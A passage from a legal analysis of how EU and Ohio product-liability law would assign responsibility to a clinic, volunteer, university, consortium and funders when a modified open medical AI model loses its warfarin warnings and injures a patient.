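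| Volunteer | Carelessness | Never offered the model for medical use | Probably not liable |
| University | Carelessness | Released research, which others then changed | Probably not liable |
| Consortium | Strict liability for a component, or carelessness | Did not supply it commercially, and it gave the warning | Very probably not liable |
| Ministry | Carelessness | Nobody had reported the fault | Probably not liable |
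| Research fund | Strict liability for having the model made | Gave a grant and did not commission a product | Very probably not liable |

The clinic is a manufacturer because the directive includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Offering the assistant to patients for free would not exempt the clinic, since the clinic uses it in its business. If a software company had built the assistant and sold it to the clinic, that company would be the manufacturer, and the patient would have to show that the clinic was careless in using it. Gomes assigns product liability to deployers of modified models, which is right for this clinic but not for every deployer.

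The clinic would probably have to bear the whole cost. The directive lets it recover money only from others who are liable under the directive, and here no one else is. The clinic could bring a claim under national contract or fault law, but the licence's disclaimer might defeat that claim.

Among the parties that gave their models away, the university has the least certain legal position. It presented its model as medical but measured only exam scores, so a court might expect it to have checked for dangerous advice, or at least to have said that it hadn't. The patient would have a much better case against the university if its own version had already lost the warnings than if the merge had removed them. If the university had a paid contract to adapt the model for clinics, its supply of the model would probably count as commercial and fall under strict liability.

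The volunteer tested the model on a few dozen questions, which was little for a medical tool but may have been enough for a hobby project. The volunteer's defence that the model was only a hobby project would be weaker if its page recommended it for patients.

A company in the consortium's place would lose the exemption for non-commercial supply. It could still show that its model gave the warning at release. The patient's best reply would be that the model was defective because the warning was too easily lost. If a company sells a model for others to fine-tune, fine-tuning is part of its foreseeable use, and a model whose drug warnings disappear after ordinary fine-tuning may be less safe than the public can expect. No court seems to have decided such a case. The patient's argument would be far stronger if comparable models kept their warnings after the same changes.

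### The same injury in Ohio

If the clinic were in Ohio, the patient would have more trouble bringing a strict liability claim. The state's product liability statute defines a product as tangible personal property intended for sale or lease, and a free download is neither tangible nor for sale. Courts also usually treat medical care as a service, so the claim against the clinic would be for malpractice or other negligence.

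| Party | Patient's claim | Best defence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Malpractice or negligence | Others share the fault | Probably liable, perhaps only in part |
| Volunteer | Negligence | No duty to test for strangers' patients | Uncertain, with little money to collect |
| University | Negligence, or a defective component | Not a product, and others changed it | Uncertain |
| Consortium | A defective component, or failure to warn | Sound on release, with no part in the integration | Probably not liable |
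| Federal repository or funder | Negligence | Government immunity | Probably not liable |

The clinic would probably be found negligent, as Buick was, because one question about warfarin would have revealed the defect. But it could reduce what it owes. In Ohio, a defendant generally pays all of a patient's economic loss only if it was more than half at fault, and a jury can assign some of the fault to people the patient did not sue.

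Suppose the patient's medical bills and lost wages total $200,000. If a jury puts 55% of the fault on the clinic, the clinic is liable for all $200,000. If the jury assigns 45% to the clinic, 25% to the university and 30% to the volunteer, the clinic owes $90,000 and the university $50,000. The patient would have to collect the other $60,000 from the volunteer, and might never receive it. In the EU case, the patient could recover everything from the clinic, however much the volunteer had contributed.

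A court in another state might reach a different result by following *Garcia* and treating the assistant as a product. The condition of each model when it was released would then matter under section 5. The patient would still have to show that the university or the consortium was in the business of supplying components. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a university that gives away a model is in that business.

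### Rulings that would settle the question

In Europe, a national court would probably refer the decisive case to the Court of Justice, which would have to decide whether a publicly funded consortium acts commercially when it gives away a model so that businesses can build on it. If the court ruled that it does, public developers would face the same strict liability as companies and would need insurance before they released anything. If the court ruled that it does not, the firm that builds the model into a product would remain the main source of compensation, and the directive would have to change before public developers could be made to pay. A ruling is likely to take years, because the directive covers only products released from 9 December 2026 and someone must first suffer an injury and sue.

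The same court could also decide whether an open licence "authorises" every later modification. EU legislators could answer that question sooner by stating, in one sentence, that general permission to modify a model does not bring other people's changes within the developer's control.

In the United States, a state's highest court could decide whether freely downloadable weights are a component under section 5, but its ruling would bind only that state. A federal statute could settle the question nationally if it expressly covered free releases and stated whether an open licence counts as authorisation. The AI LEAD Act would need clearer wording on both points to do that.
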